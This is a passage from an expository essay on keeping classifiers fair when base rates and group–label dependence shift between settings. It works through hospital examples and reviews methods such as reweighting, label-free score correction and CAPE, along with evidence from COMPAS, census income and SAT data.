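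A model can satisfy parity at every site and still make useful predictions if it can use a feature that is equally common in both groups. Suppose everyone has a 10% risk of illness, a gene adds 20 percentage points and smoking adds 40. Half of each group carries the gene at every hospital. At site 1, a quarter of each group smokes. At site 2, three quarters of group a and nobody in group b smoke. The base rates of illness are again 30% for both groups at site 1, and 50% for group a and 20% for group b at site 2. A classifier that flags carriers and ignores smoking flags half of each group at both sites. Its flags are still informative at site 2, where 60% of carriers and 40% of non-carriers in group a are ill, compared with 30% and 10% in group b.

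This classifier meets demographic parity whatever the smoking rates, but it ignores the stronger risk factor. At site 2 it detects 60% of ill people in group a and 75% in group b. The example satisfies FEDORA's assumption that P(Y | X, A) is stable, but not its assumption that the semantic factor has one value per class. A defender of FEDORA would do better to drop the second assumption or use a different notion of fairness. Zhao and colleagues note that their framework also works with equality of opportunity, which does not conflict with the invariance penalty.

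### Treating groups differently, or adapting on arrival

A model can also reach demographic parity by treating the same signs of disease differently in each group. FLAIR, the method in *Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), allows this because it takes the sensitive attribute as an input. It splits each image into content and style, with no separate sensitive factor. It sorts the content of each group into clusters and replaces each person's content with a weighted average of prototypes, which are the cluster centers. A penalty makes the average weight of each prototype the same in both groups, so the classifier receives a similar mix of prototypes from each group. Li and colleagues also want individual fairness, which means similar people should get similar predictions.

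Such a correction fits only the base rates of the training data. Suppose a model with this correction can recognize the disease perfectly and is trained at site 2, where it must assign 35% of each group to an "ill" prototype. It then has to classify 150 of the 500 ill patients in group a as healthy, and 150 of the 800 healthy patients in group b as ill. With the same error rates at site 1, it would classify 21% of group a and 43% of group b as ill, although 30% of each group is ill. The correction would therefore create a gap between the groups at site 1, where an uncorrected model would have none.

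Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *FEED*, relax the requirement that the target domain supply no data. Their method learns a starting point from which a classifier can adapt to a new domain. Each round of training adapts the model to one small set of examples, then adjusts the starting point so that the adapted model does well on another set. Engineers can then adapt the model to a new hospital with data from a few of its patients. Jiang and colleagues write that the dependence "may not be strictly domain-invariant or domain-specific", so they don't commit to either assumption.

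A few patients may be enough to adjust a model to a new scanner, but they give only a rough estimate of base rates. With 20 labelled patients from each group at site 2, the estimated difference in base rates would have a standard error of 14 percentage points, when the true difference is 30. FEED also builds its synthetic copies the same way FEDORA does and penalizes the same parity gap, so parity still conflicts with accuracy.

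### Choosing a notion of fairness that can transfer

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization*, avoid the conflict by aiming for equalized odds. Their reason is that demographic parity ignores whether predictions are correct. Their bound on the equalized-odds gap in an unseen target has three terms:

- how much the prediction reveals about a person's group, among people with the same label in the same source domain;
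- how far the target differs from the pooled sources in P(X | Y, A);
- how much the prediction reveals about the source domain, among people with the same label and group.

As in Pham and colleagues' bound, training can't reduce the second term. The first and third grow when some combination of group and label is rare in the training data. If only base rates change, the second term is zero, whereas any change in base rates counts as distance in FEDORA's bound. The second term is therefore much less of a concern here, provided the disease looks the same within each group at the new hospital.

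To reduce the other two terms, Lian and colleagues first train one network to represent the domain and another to represent the group. They then freeze both and train the main network so that, among people with the same label, its internal representation is as unrelated as possible to those of the frozen networks. They measure the relation with distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two variables are independent. The model takes as an input the weight that balances accuracy against fairness, so a hospital can choose the balance after training.

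The method assumes that fairness concerns the same groups in every domain, but one hospital may have to be fair by sex and another by both sex and age. With n possible attributes, there are 2ⁿ combinations (eight for three attributes), and existing methods need a separate model for each. *Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes Across Domains* (Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single model that learns two representations, one for accuracy that is invariant across all domains and one for fairness that is invariant only across domains with the same sensitive attributes.

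Another approach is counterfactual fairness, which, like the condition that Veitch and colleagues study, requires that a prediction would have been the same had the attribute been different. In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness-aware Domain Generalization in Changing Environments*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) aim for it in domains that follow one another in time, such as successive years. An engineer first divides the features into those the attribute causes and the rest. In census records with sex as the attribute, Lin and colleagues count occupation and type of employer among the features that sex causes.

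The model then represents each of the two sets with one hidden variable for lasting information and one for domain-specific information. A recurrent network, which processes sequences, models how the domain-specific variables drift from year to year. One penalty discourages predictions that change when the sensitive attribute flips. Another makes the lasting information in the attribute's effects independent of the attribute. The prediction uses only lasting information, so the recurrent network helps filter out the drift but doesn't forecast next year's base rates.

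The groups can still have different rates of positive predictions, because the model may use features that are correlated with the attribute but not caused by it. If smoking is more common in group a only because of where its members live, the model can use smoking in full, but if belonging to the group causes people to smoke, the model can use only the part of smoking that group membership doesn't explain. Whether a prediction counts as fair therefore depends on the causal diagram, and two engineers with the same data could draw different ones.

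*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* shows more directly which notion belongs to which shift. In this paper, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) define a classifier as fair if a chosen rate stays the same when the composition of the population changes. They consider two kinds of change. In the first, group sizes change but P(X, Y | A) stays fixed. If π is the share of group a, the share of all patients whom the classifier marks positive is

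r_b + π(r_a − r_b),

where r_a and r_b are the shares within each group. The slope of this line is the demographic-parity gap, so the overall rate stays constant exactly when parity holds. At site 2, where half the patients belong to group a, the shadow classifier marks 34.5% of all patients positive. If group a made up 90% of the patients, it would mark 42.9%.

In the second kind of change, P(X | Y, A) and the overall share of ill patients stay fixed, but the share of group a among the ill changes, which alters the dependence. The overall true positive rate also changes linearly with this share, with a slope equal to the gap between the groups' true positive rates. A classifier is therefore stable under this change exactly when it satisfies equality of opportunity, whereas demographic parity protects a hospital against a change in group sizes when base rates are fixed.

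Taturyan and colleagues also propose training many classifiers on versions of the data with different group proportions and combining them so that the chosen rate stays close to a target level. Their method guarantees a limit on how far the rate can drift from that level, for every proportion within a chosen range at once and without knowledge of the new population. An ordinary parity constraint controls only the slope. But the guarantee covers only the kind of change the engineers trained for. When Taturyan and colleagues trained a model on Californian census records and applied it to 11 other states, the rate of positive predictions was not completely flat, which is consistent with the states differing in more than the sizes of their racial groups.

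### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy elsewhere

Someone who wants one model for every hospital also needs to know whether a fairness constraint will make it more or less accurate in each one. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, first study a constraint that gives two groups the same average loss. They assume that each model's average loss within a group is the same in the source and the target, so its overall average loss can differ between the two only if the groups' relative sizes do.

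Suppose an unconstrained model misclassifies 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while the best model with equal error rates misclassifies 18% of each. By their theorem, the two models have the same overall error when the majority share is (30 − 18)/(30 − 10) = 60%. If the majority makes up 80% of the target, the constraint raises the overall error from 14% to 18%. If it makes up 40%, the constraint lowers the error from 22% to 18%. A constraint that lowers accuracy at the training hospital can therefore raise it at a hospital where the minority share is larger.

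Maity and colleagues assume that each model's average loss for every combination of group and label is stable across domains, and that the most accurate classifier in the target domain satisfies equalized odds. Under these assumptions, training with equalized odds as a constraint recovers that classifier however much the dependence changes, provided the overall share of positives is the same in both domains. In a test on the COMPAS records, with groups resampled to equal sizes, the constraint raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2%, but lowered it slightly on data like the training set.

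Each assumption matters. Maity and colleagues construct a case where the best target classifier is fair, but enforcing fairness in training still makes the model worse in the target domain. If the aim were demographic parity and base rates differed, the best target classifier would usually not be fair.

Sites 1 and 2 narrowly fail the simple condition, because 30% of patients are ill at one and 35% at the other. Maity and colleagues also give an exact condition, which can hold despite some differences of this kind. But whether it holds depends on how group and label are distributed in the target, so engineers can't check it without data from the new hospital.

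## The view that the dependence must be measured where the model is used

If a condition for fairness depends on how group and label are distributed at a new hospital, the hospital can collect data to measure that distribution. Some researchers think no assumption about the dependence can replace a local estimate. They would have each hospital estimate how common the disease is in each group of its own patients, then retrain the model, correct its scores or adjust its thresholds to match.

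Medical researchers already recommend estimating prevalence in the whole population where a model will be used. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) covers 30 medical image classification tasks and proposes a workflow that begins with this estimate. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), common ways of developing models still don't account enough for changes in prevalence. Fairness researchers apply the same idea by estimating prevalence separately for each group.

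### How the local base rates limit fairness

Roh and colleagues prove that the difference between the groups' base rates limits how fair a useful classifier can be. Suppose a classifier meets both demographic parity and equalized odds to within ε, so that the groups' acceptance rates, true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by at most ε. The difference in acceptance rates can be written as

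acceptance_a − acceptance_b = (p_a − p_b)(TPR_b − FPR_b) + p_a(TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a)(FPR_a − FPR_b).

The last two terms form a weighted average of two differences that are each at most ε in size, so together they are at most ε. The left side is also at most ε. The remaining term can therefore be no larger than 2ε:

|p_a − p_b| × |TPR_b − FPR_b| ≤ 2ε.

The same holds with group a's error rates. If TPR − FPR is 0.6, a base-rate difference of 0.20 makes ε at least 0.06, while a difference of 0.05 makes it at least 0.015. A hospital that wants both notions to hold within 5 points can't achieve this when the difference is 0.20, but may be able to when it is 0.05. At site 2, where the difference is 0.30, ε is at least 0.09.

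The local base rates also determine how much accuracy a model loses by meeting demographic parity. As with FLAIR's correction, a model adjusted to meet parity at one set of base rates can misclassify patients needlessly and violate parity at another. Similarly, in a simulation by Roh and colleagues, the classifiers that best balanced accuracy and parity when the sensitive attribute and label were strongly dependent were not the best when the dependence was weak.

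### Training for the local dependence

Roh and colleagues' remedy is to change the training data before training the model:

1. Take a sample of people from the target domain and record each person's group and label. Their features aren't needed.
2. Estimate the difference between the groups' base rates, with a range for the likely error.
3. Find new proportions for the four combinations of group and label in the training data. They should be as close as possible to the old ones, but their base-rate difference must lie within the estimated range. The group sizes and the overall share of positives may change only by a set allowance, which was 10 percentage points in the experiments.
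4. Draw a new training set in these proportions, and train on it with any method that enforces fairness.

For example, suppose engineers have data from site 2 and want a model for site 1, where the two groups have equal base rates. If they set both allowances to zero, ill members of group a must fall from 25% of the data to 17.5%, so each gets a weight of 0.7. Healthy members of group a get a weight of 1.3, ill members of group b 1.75 and healthy members of group b 0.81. Both groups then have a base rate of 35%. These rates are equal, as they are at site 1, but too high, since 30% of each group is ill there. Engineers who have measured the base rates at site 1 could also weight the data to match them.

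The weights change how many ill members of group a the data contain, but not what their X-rays look like. The new training set therefore resembles the target only if P(X | Y, A) is the same in both places. Measuring the base rates means we don't have to make assumptions about them, but we still have to make assumptions about the features. Roh and colleagues say that their method works best when the features don't change, though it doesn't strictly require this.

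They tested it with three existing methods for fair training. They measured unfairness for demographic parity as the largest difference between one group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, which for two equal groups is half the usual gap. In the synthetic data, the base-rate difference was half as large in the test set as in the training set. With the new training set, the unfairness of FairBatch, which adjusts how often each group appears during training, fell from 0.048 to 0.003, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.6%. This was about as good as training FairBatch on the test distribution. An older remedy, which reweights the data to remove as much of the dependence as possible, had an unfairness of 0.055. The other two methods improved less, from 0.038 to 0.034 and from 0.032 to 0.017.

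On the COMPAS records, with sex as the sensitive attribute, unfairness fell with all three methods, for example from 0.038 to 0.027 with FairBatch. Some of these improvements were smaller than the variation between runs. When the researchers required both demographic parity and equalized odds, two methods improved and one became slightly worse.

The benefit was larger when the dependence changed more. When the correlation in the test set was only 10% as strong as in training, the new training set reduced FairBatch's unfairness from 0.108 to 0.003. When the correlation was stronger in the test set than in training, FairBatch could reach a high level of fairness only with the new training set, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

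Roh and colleagues created most of these test sets by resampling people according to group and label, which keeps P(X | Y, A) fixed. In a more realistic test on income data, they trained models on US census records from the 1990s and used them on records from the 2010s, in which the features had changed too. From 1,000 of the newer records, they estimated a base-rate difference between men and women of 0.140; the true figure was 0.147. With this estimate, FairBatch's unfairness fell from 0.128 to 0.068 and its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 69.4%. Training on the newer data gave 0.044 and 70.4%, so the estimate closed most of the gap on both measures using only the group and label of each of the 1,000 records.

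That estimate was more accurate than its sample size guarantees. Under the bound Roh and colleagues use, an estimate from 500 men and 500 women has an error of at most about 0.12 with 90% confidence, so they also tested the method with wrong estimates. In one experiment, the true correlation was 60% of the training value, and they gave the method values between 10% and 70%. Fairness improved only for values above 30%, both on synthetic data and on the COMPAS records, so a badly wrong estimate can be worse than none. Giving the method a range is safer, because the method then changes the training data as little as the range allows. With the widest range they tried, the results were close to those without adjustment.

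### Correcting scores without local labels

Local labels can take a long time to collect. A hospital that wants to predict heart disease may have to wait years to learn who developed it. Asiaee and Aryan's algorithm, TAP-GPPS, needs only the features and groups of the new patients. It relies on P(X | Y, A) being the same at both hospitals.

The algorithm begins by estimating each group's base rate. The shadow classifier shows how this is possible. At site 2 it marks 45% of group a as positive. If its true and false positive rates are still 80% and 10%, only one base rate can produce that figure:

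p_a = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50.

For group b, where the model marks 24% as positive, the same calculation gives 0.20. Asiaee and Aryan use this kind of estimator and another based on scores. The second starts with the old base rate, corrects every patient's score for it, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats these steps until the base rate stops changing.

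The hospital next corrects the scores. If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that a patient is ill as the old odds times the ratio of the new p/(1−p) to the old. For group a, p/(1−p) rises from 3/7 at site 1 to 1 at site 2, which multiplies the odds by 2.33. For group b, it falls from 3/7 to 1/4, which multiplies them by 0.58. A site 1 score of 0.50, which means odds of 1, therefore becomes 0.70 in group a and 0.37 in group b. If the scores were calibrated within groups at site 1, the corrected scores are calibrated at site 2, and the hospital can compute them without knowing whether any of its own patients are ill.

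Finally, the algorithm sets a threshold for each group. To achieve demographic parity, it tries a series of acceptance rates and, for each rate, finds the thresholds that would mark that share of each group as positive. It then estimates the resulting error from the old error rates and the new base rates, and picks the acceptance rate with the lowest estimated error. A hospital that wants equalized odds can keep its old thresholds, because each group's error rates stay the same when P(X | Y, A) is stable. Predictive parity is much harder to restore without labels, according to Asiaee and Aryan.

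In a synthetic test, the two groups' base rates changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. TAP-GPPS reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 0.106 to 0.020, but accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%. The equalized-odds gap also rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, and the gap in predictive value rose from 0.14 to 0.23.

Roh and colleagues' derivation explains why equalized odds had to worsen. It implies the acceptance gap and the larger of the two error-rate gaps must add up to at least the base-rate difference times TPR − FPR. If TPR − FPR is about 0.6 and the base rates differ by 0.20, the two gaps must add up to at least about 0.12. With an acceptance gap of 0.02, at least one of the error rates must then differ between the groups by at least about 0.10.

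Asiaee and Aryan also tried setting the thresholds without correcting the scores, which did almost as well, with an acceptance gap of 0.023. This is because the correction raises or lowers the scores in a group without changing their order, so a threshold that accepts the top 40% of the group accepts the same people either way. A hospital that only wants equal acceptance rates can count them directly and doesn't need to know its base rates. It needs the base rates to decide how many patients to accept, or to tell a patient what a score means.

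On the Adult census records, with gender as the attribute, TAP-GPPS nearly eliminated the acceptance gap. The accuracy cost grew with the difference between the groups' base rates:

| Target base rates | Acceptance gap before | Acceptance gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 14.9 points | 0.4 points | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 15% and 40% | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 84.6% | 82.1% |
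| 8% and 45% | 21.6 points | 0.6 points | not reported | 80.6% |

Asiaee and Aryan created these shifts by resampling, so their assumption holds in every row. If P(Y | X, A) is stable instead, the algorithm can make scores less accurate. In the example with two risk levels, doctors at site 1 flag 75% of the patients who fall ill and 3.6% of those who don't. At site 2 they flag 50% of group a and 12.5% of group b. The algorithm would estimate base rates of 65% for group a and 12.5% for group b, when the true rates are 50% and 20%. It would then raise the score of low-risk patients in group a from the correct 0.10 to about 0.33.

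The unlabeled data cannot reveal this mistake, because they are equally compatible with both sets of base rates. A labeled sample would reveal it by showing that 50% of group a is ill rather than 65%. A hospital that does not collect labels therefore has to be more certain about what causes what.

### A jump in the COMPAS records

Biswas and Mukherjee's method, CAPE, aims for proportional equality (acceptance rates in the same ratio as base rates) and also estimates the new base rates without labels. For each group, it trains ten classifiers on samples of the training data with base rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It then uses the classifier whose share of positive predictions on the new data is closest to the estimated base rate.

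CAPE was trained on the 2013 COMPAS records and tested on the 2014 ones, in which the base rates rise to 64% for white defendants and 71% for Black defendants. CAPE estimated these rates at 59% and 64%. The table compares its predictions with those of a classifier trained only for accuracy.

| | Accuracy only, white | Accuracy only, Black | CAPE, white | CAPE, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | 28% | 54% | 61% | 62% |
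| False positive rate | 13% | 26% | 46% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 63% | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 68% | 64% | 69% |

CAPE came closer to proportional equality and equalized odds, and was more accurate for both groups. But it wrongly labeled many more people as future offenders, including more than three times as many white defendants.

The increase in reoffending that CAPE adapted to appears to be largely a data error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had followed defendants only until the end of March 2016, so it could not observe anyone screened after April 1, 2014 for two full years. It dropped these people from its two-year file if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. As a result, all 998 people in the file who were screened after that date are reoffenders.

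Biswas and Mukherjee appear to have used this file, judging by the number of records. If so, about 880 of their 1,809 test records come from the months in which the file contains only reoffenders. Without those records, the base rates for 2014 would be roughly 33% for white defendants, no higher than in 2013, and 40% for Black defendants, down from 49%. A court that used CAPE on this evidence would have raised its false positive rates in response to an increase in reoffending that had not happened.

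The same error inflates the base rates in Chouldechova's calculation. Barenstein's corrected figures are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, instead of 51% and 39%. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.8 times the rate for white defendants, instead of 1.6 times. ProPublica's finding stands because the correction leaves the false positive rates unchanged and barely affects the false negative rates, as expected when a sample includes too many positives who otherwise resemble the other positives.

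CAPE's estimates were close to the true base rates in the file, so more accurate estimates would not have helped. The file did not represent the people a court would judge. A hospital could make the same mistake by estimating its base rates from patients whose diagnosis is complete, if doctors confirm a disease faster than they rule it out.

### Fair at each hospital or fair overall

Measuring the dependence locally also raises the question of whether a model should be fair at each hospital or across all of them together. This question arises in federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without exchanging their records. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) concentrates on demographic parity and shows that neither kind of fairness guarantees the other.

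In one of their examples, 90% of one bank's customers are women and 90% of another's are men. The model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second. Within each bank, men and women have the same approval rate. But if the banks are equal in size, 90% of all men get a loan while only 10% of all women do.

The reverse can happen when the dependence differs between places. Suppose a third hospital has the opposite base rates to site 2, with 20% in group a and 50% in group b. The shadow classifier marks 45% of group a and 24% of group b as positive at site 2, and 24% of group a and 45% of group b at the third hospital. If the two hospitals have the same number of patients from each group, the classifier marks 34.5% of each group as positive overall. An audit of the pooled data would show parity, although there is a gap of 21 points at each hospital.

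Hamman and Dutta measure unfairness by how much information a prediction gives about a person's group, either over all clients or within each client. They split these two amounts into parts:

global disparity = unique disparity + redundant disparity

local disparity = unique disparity + masked disparity

Unique disparity appears both within clients and overall, as when a model approves only men at every bank. Redundant disparity arises when knowing a person's client helps predict both their group and the model's prediction, as in the example of the two banks. Masked disparity arises when differences within clients cancel out across them, as with site 2 and its opposite. A model that is fair at every client is therefore fair overall exactly when it has no redundant disparity. There is none if every client has the same proportion of each group, but hospitals can't control who lives nearby.

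Hamman and Dutta also show how to calculate the highest accuracy that any model could reach for given limits on local and global disparity. The calculation requires only the number of people with each combination of group, label and client. Hospitals could share these counts without sharing patient records, and each hospital needs its own counts anyway to measure the dependence in its data.

People who favor measuring the dependence locally usually want fairness to hold locally too, because the model is used on each patient at one hospital. However, a regulator who compares outcomes across a country may find large differences between groups even if every hospital has met its own fairness target.

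### What a hospital needs to know about its patients

All these methods require the sensitive attribute, which many hospitals and lenders don't record. TAP-GPPS needs every patient's group, because both the correction and the threshold depend on it. The law may not allow thresholds that depend on a patient's group. Roh and colleagues' method needs group data only for a local sample, since the finished model can make predictions from other features.

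Errors in recording the attribute also distort the measured dependence. If site 2 recorded the wrong group for 10% of the patients in each group, the base rates would appear to be 47% and 23%, and the difference would shrink from 30 points to 24. Roh and colleagues tested a related problem by randomly changing the recorded group of some people in the training data. With 10% of records changed, their adjustment reduced FairBatch's unfairness only from 0.087 to 0.069. With 30% changed, unfairness fell from 0.165 to 0.101.

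Small groups are a more serious problem. Roh and colleagues' bound requires about 876 people from each group to estimate the difference in base rates to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. This bound is cautious. An ordinary calculation of sampling error gives about 190, but a small hospital may not have even that many patients from a minority.

Without labels, the estimate is even noisier, because the method divides the sampling error by TPR − FPR. With the shadow classifier, the standard error for group b at site 2 would be 2.7 points with 500 patients and 8.6 points with 50, compared with 1.8 and 5.7 if labels were available. In Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic test, it took roughly 500 unlabeled patients per group to bring the acceptance gap below 5 points.

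When base rates have barely changed, a noisy estimate can be less accurate than the old figure. Biswas and Mukherjee also used a US survey of medical care, in which the base rate for white people was 25.3% in both years. CAPE's estimate for the second year was 27.3%.

*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) describes a correction that went wrong with little data. Its model predicts which patients with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. The base rate differed by 32.8 points between the original and the new patients, and the scores needed correcting. With 205 new patients available for the correction, the researchers compared two methods by their calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when scores are too extreme. A simple method that fits two numbers brought the slope close enough to 1 that the remaining difference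 could have been chance. A more flexible method overcorrected and produced a slope of 0.14. These figures are for all patients together, and correcting each group separately would have left fewer patients for each correction.

A hospital with few patients from a group can protect itself by using simple corrections and acting only on large differences. Roh and colleagues' use of a range automatically rules out acting on small differences, since it leaves the training data unchanged if the old base-rate difference is still plausible. For a very small group, this means the hospital is again assuming that the dependence hasn't changed.

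Collecting data from more patients doesn't help when labels are wrong more often in one group than in another. Suppose doctors at site 2 miss half of the disease in group b, so that its recorded base rate is 10% instead of 20%. A patient from group b with a site 1 score of 0.50 should get a corrected score of 0.37, but using the recorded base rate would lower it to 0.21. The correction would then make doctors even less likely to examine the patients whose disease they already miss. An estimate from unlabeled data would avoid this error because it doesn't use site 2's diagnoses. But it relies on error rates measured at site 1, so errors in the diagnoses there would affect it.

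## How much the dependence varies between real populations

A hospital could skip these measurements if its base rates were close enough to those of the training population. With the shadow classifier's error rates, the gap in acceptance rates is 0.7 times the difference in base rates. If that difference changes by 3 points, the acceptance gap moves by only about 2 points, which a small audit would probably miss. A change of 20 points moves the gap by 14.

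### Income across US states

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which Chen and colleagues also used for their census test. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year earlier, has a job, or takes more than 20 minutes to get to work. Each task has 255 versions, one for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

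For the income task, Ding and colleagues trained models in single states, tested each one in the 49 other states, and compared its acceptance rates between racial groups. Accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates both varied substantially, and either could rise or fall. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group made a model meet demographic parity in its training state, but the model could still violate parity in other states.

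These results are only indirect evidence that the dependence between race and income differs between states. A fixed model's acceptance rates depend on people's features, not their actual incomes, so the results show that the features of each racial group differ from state to state. Each group's base rate could still be the same in every state, but only if the differences in features that predict income happened to cancel out.

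The accuracy lost by setting separate thresholds also varied, from less than 1% in some states to nearly 5% in others. The loss depends as much on the size of the minority as on the strength of the dependence. Even a perfect classifier has to make some mistakes to reach parity, and the smallest possible share of mistakes is the base-rate difference times the smaller group's share of the population. If the base rates differ by 20 points in every state, reaching parity lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by at least 0.4 points where the minority makes up 2% of the population and by at least 5 points where it makes up 25%.

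Engineers can also correct one model for the whole country or a separate model for each state. Ding and colleagues compared the two, measuring the gap in acceptance rates between white and Black people across the country:

| | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
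| Separate thresholds for each group | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The state models are about a point more accurate with or without the correction, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning each state's income patterns rather than from setting the fairness thresholds locally. The table can't show how fair the national model is within each state, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in a national figure, as in the example of site 2 and its mirror image.

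### Income over time

The older Adult dataset, which more than 300 fairness papers have used, comes from a 1994 census survey. In that year, about 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A simple model is 85% accurate overall but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women, because it is nearly always right when it predicts a low income for them.

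These base rates depend heavily on the income threshold that defines the label. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with each person's exact income, so that they could move the threshold between about $6,000 and $70,000. The gaps in acceptance rates and true positive rates both changed substantially as the threshold moved, even though the people and the year stayed the same. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000, which was close to the median income, than at one near $50,000.

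Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed income threshold. By 2018, about 37% of the people in the new income task earned more than $50,000. Even if every income had risen by the same percentage since 1994, each group's base rate would have changed, and the dependence would probably have changed too. Roh and colleagues found a different dependence between sex and income in records from the 1990s and the 2010s, and a fixed threshold may explain part of that difference. Base rates and the dependence can also change when doctors lower the blood sugar level at which they diagnose diabetes.

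The moving threshold also complicates Ding and colleagues' comparison of models trained on the 1994 and 2018 data. The true positive rate rose from 58.0% to 66.5% for white people and from 46.5% to 51.7% for Black people, so the gap widened from 11.5 to 14.8 points. They conclude that neither larger datasets nor the passage of time automatically reduces disparities. That seems right, but the wider gap isn't clear evidence that inequality grew, since $50,000 was a less exclusive income in 2018 than in 1994.

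They found much more stability over shorter periods. They trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in acceptance rates between racial groups stayed essentially constant. A model they had adjusted to satisfy parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. They ask why fairness seems more stable over time than between places, but leave the question open.

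This may be partly because demographic parity ignores the label. If the features within each group stay the same, a fixed model's acceptance rates stay the same too, however much the groups' incomes change. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that within a state, the features hardly changed between 2014 and 2018 while income did. In these conditions, a bank that requires only demographic parity could rely on a four-year-old correction. But the result doesn't show that the dependence between race and income was constant, so it doesn't show that predictive parity would also hold.

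### Grades at equal test scores

College admissions provide data from many more institutions, but on P(Y | X, A) rather than base rates. Psychologists who study admissions tests ask whether students from different groups with the same test scores later earn the same grades. A difference is called differential prediction, and it bears on the view that calibration carries over. If the difference between groups is the same at every college, one formula that includes group membership could work for all of them.

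Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, examined this variation using data on students who entered 176 US colleges between 2006 and 2008. They predicted first-year grades from high-school grades and scores on three sections of the SAT, an admissions test. They treated each entering class at each college as one sample.

| Comparison | Students | Samples | Average difference in grades at equal scores |
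|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 257,336 and 220,433 | 339 | Women 0.15 higher |
| Black and white | 29,734 and 304,372 | 247 | Black students 0.19 lower |
| Hispanic and white | 35,681 and 308,818 | 264 | Hispanic students 0.10 lower |

On average, a formula that ignores group membership predicts grades that are slightly too low for women and slightly too high for Black and Hispanic students. But the samples varied a good deal. In many of them, the difference between groups reached 0.25 points in one direction or the other on a grade scale of 0 to 4, and in some it reached 0.50 for students with unusually high or low scores. At one college, Black and white students with equal scores earned almost exactly the same grades. At another, Hispanic students earned 0.2 points less than white students with equal scores.

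Some of this spread must be due to chance. The average sample contained about 120 Black students, and some could have as few as 15. If students with the same scores typically differ by 0.6 grade points, a difference estimated from 15 students has a standard error of about 0.15. Colleges also see grades only for the students they admit, which distorts the statistics. Aguinis and colleagues adjusted for sample size, this selection, the proportions of each group, differences in the groups' scores, and differences in how widely scores were spread. Variation remained, and they concluded that differential prediction does not generalize from one college to another.

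Two assumptions made by Aguinis and colleagues could matter here. Their adjustment for selection assumes that admissions officers didn't use unrecorded information that also predicts grades, which is doubtful where officers read essays and references. Their analysis also treats the classes entering one college in different years as independent samples. In defense of this, they report that the grouping of classes within colleges accounted for only 0.4% of the total variation. If that means two classes from one college are hardly more alike than two from different colleges, lasting differences between colleges can't explain much of the spread.

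Dahlke (2019), in *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, reports analyses that refute the earlier findings, and finds that the differences by sex and by ethnicity do generalize in college admissions. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021), a study with funding and data from the College Board, which runs the SAT, also finds that the long-observed trends by race and ethnicity generalize. It stresses that researchers should test the combined score a college uses, not each component separately. Testing the components separately could account for some of the disagreement, because the sections of the SAT overlap, so the weight each one gets can vary between colleges even if the combined prediction hardly changes.

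The two sides may also mean different things by "generalize". Black students could earn lower grades than white students with equal scores at almost every college, by 0.1 points at some and 0.3 at others. The trend would then hold nearly everywhere, but a fixed correction of 0.19 points would be slightly wrong at most colleges. For someone moving a model between colleges, the size of that error matters more than whether the variation is exactly zero. An error of 0.1 on a four-point scale seems tolerable for many purposes, so this is one of the better cases for treating a relation as stable.

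It's less clear that the stable factor is group membership itself. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, studied students who graduated from New York City public high schools in 2011. They suggest that Black and Hispanic students may earn lower college grades than predicted partly because of the high schools they attended, where students of every race did worse in college than their scores predicted. If so, the difference between groups at a college depends on which high schools its students come from, and it could be much smaller at a college that recruits its Black and white students from the same schools.

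### Police stops and photographs

Zhao and colleagues publish a dependence score for every domain in the four datasets on which they tested FEDORA. Their formula defines the score as a difference between base rates, but the published scores appear to be the lower base rate divided by the higher, so a score near 1 means almost no dependence and a score near 0 means strong dependence. On images of colored digits, an ordinary model was about 96% accurate in a domain with a score of 0.87. A model this accurate accepts each group at close to its base rate, and its lower acceptance rate was 89% of the higher one. If the base rates differed by 87 points, the lower acceptance rate could be at most a small fraction of the higher. The acceptance ratios in the other two digit domains also match their scores.

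| Dataset | Groups | Label | Ratio of base rates by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
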